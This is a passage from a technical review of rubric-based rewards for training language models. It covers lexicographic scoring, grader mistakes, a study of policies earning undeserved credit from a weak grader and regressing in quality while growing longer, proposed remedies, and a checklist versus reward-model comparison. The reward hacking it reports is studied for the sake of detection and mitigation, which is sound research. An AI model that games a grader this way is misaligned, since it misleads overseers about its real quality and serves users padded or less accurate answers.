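Under the printed formula, a proposal that fails two primary items earns more than a perfect one. A policy that fixes one of those failures loses three points. The rule in the last column gives a true lexicographic order, because all four secondary items together are worth less than one primary item. (Vamplew and colleagues' argument that a single number cannot express a strict order applies to continuous scores, not to a short list of yes-or-no items.)

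The experiment gives little evidence about how well ordering works, because its comparisons test the effect of written feedback, not whether this reward works better than an ordinary sum. Many proposals also probably received the plain sum of all nine items, since by the paper's averages the trained model's first drafts passed only about 1.5 of the five primary items and its revised drafts about 3.2. After revision, the trained model did better than the untrained one on risks (35% against 19%) and method (58% against 39%) but worse on length (18% against 33%). The paper attributes the weakness on length to the priority of the primary items, which is plausible because length adds nothing to the reward once four of them pass.

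Strict ordering also makes a grader's mistakes more serious. If the grader wrongly marks a primary item as failed, the response cannot make up for it by passing every secondary item. Sodhi and colleagues similarly found the caps in ARGO's early rubrics brittle and easy to misapply.

### Policies that pass the rubric without improving

Song lists several known biases of language models used as graders, including favoring longer answers and the output of their own model family. Training can amplify such weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then checked the results.

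The main measure covers rubric items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items

If a policy starts earning credit for ten equally weighted items and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
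| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the new credit was eventually undeserved. Its mistakes were split about evenly among accepting a response that met only part of an item, giving credit for something the response never stated, and accepting a related idea in place of the required one. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit as the 7-billion-parameter one, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem. Gunjal and colleagues used the same grader, although their shorter training may have limited the problem.

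A better grader cannot help with criteria that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the model it started from. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated both on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
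|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This is a masked regression, even though the reward came from a detailed written list. The researchers classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was on items about verified correctness or things to avoid. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. As a result, the policy met more of the items about inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%), while its responses became 2.8 times as long.

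The comparison without a rubric is not neutral either, because its instructions told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and described padding as a fault, which would count against a long answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and they describe the link between the kind of item and the loss of quality as a correlation. Still, the result makes the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret, because HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to items about inclusion, and the policy that lost the comparison without a rubric had improved on HealthBench.

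### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader, which roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide, without an outside grader, when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, have it write an answer, then measure how likely the policy would be to write that answer without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning to write such answers unprompted. In every main run, the likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

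*Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training with a second, stronger grader from another model family. Every 20 steps, both graders mark the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts, and the researchers record the share of items that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors during training to revise criteria and adjust the weights of groups of criteria, while keeping the original requirements. This could add a missing criterion once the policy starts to exploit its absence, provided that the training process flags the new behaviour as an error.

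Other researchers try to write better rubrics from the start. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, has a model contrast responses to the same prompt and derive both hard rules and broader principles from the differences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) alternates between training the rubric writer and training the grader. On its benchmarks, an untrained grader scored 64.9 without a rubric and 71.3 with one, while the trained pair scored 76.2 with a vote over five attempts.

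### Checklists against ArmoRM

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares checklists with ArmoRM and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. The researchers used each reward model to choose preference pairs, then trained policies on those pairs with DPO.

Checklists improved every measure on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, while the reward models made most of them worse. ArmoRM also caused a significant drop on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. But it improved results on AlpacaEval, which measures overall preference, and on InFoBench, another test of instruction following.

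In these results, checklists have the clearest advantage on tests that resemble checklists. On AlpacaEval, the policy trained with Skywork beat the one trained with checklists by a large margin. Skywork and ArmoRM also scored much higher than checklists on RewardBench, although they were generally less useful for training the policy. ArmoRM's high RewardBench score is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a reward.
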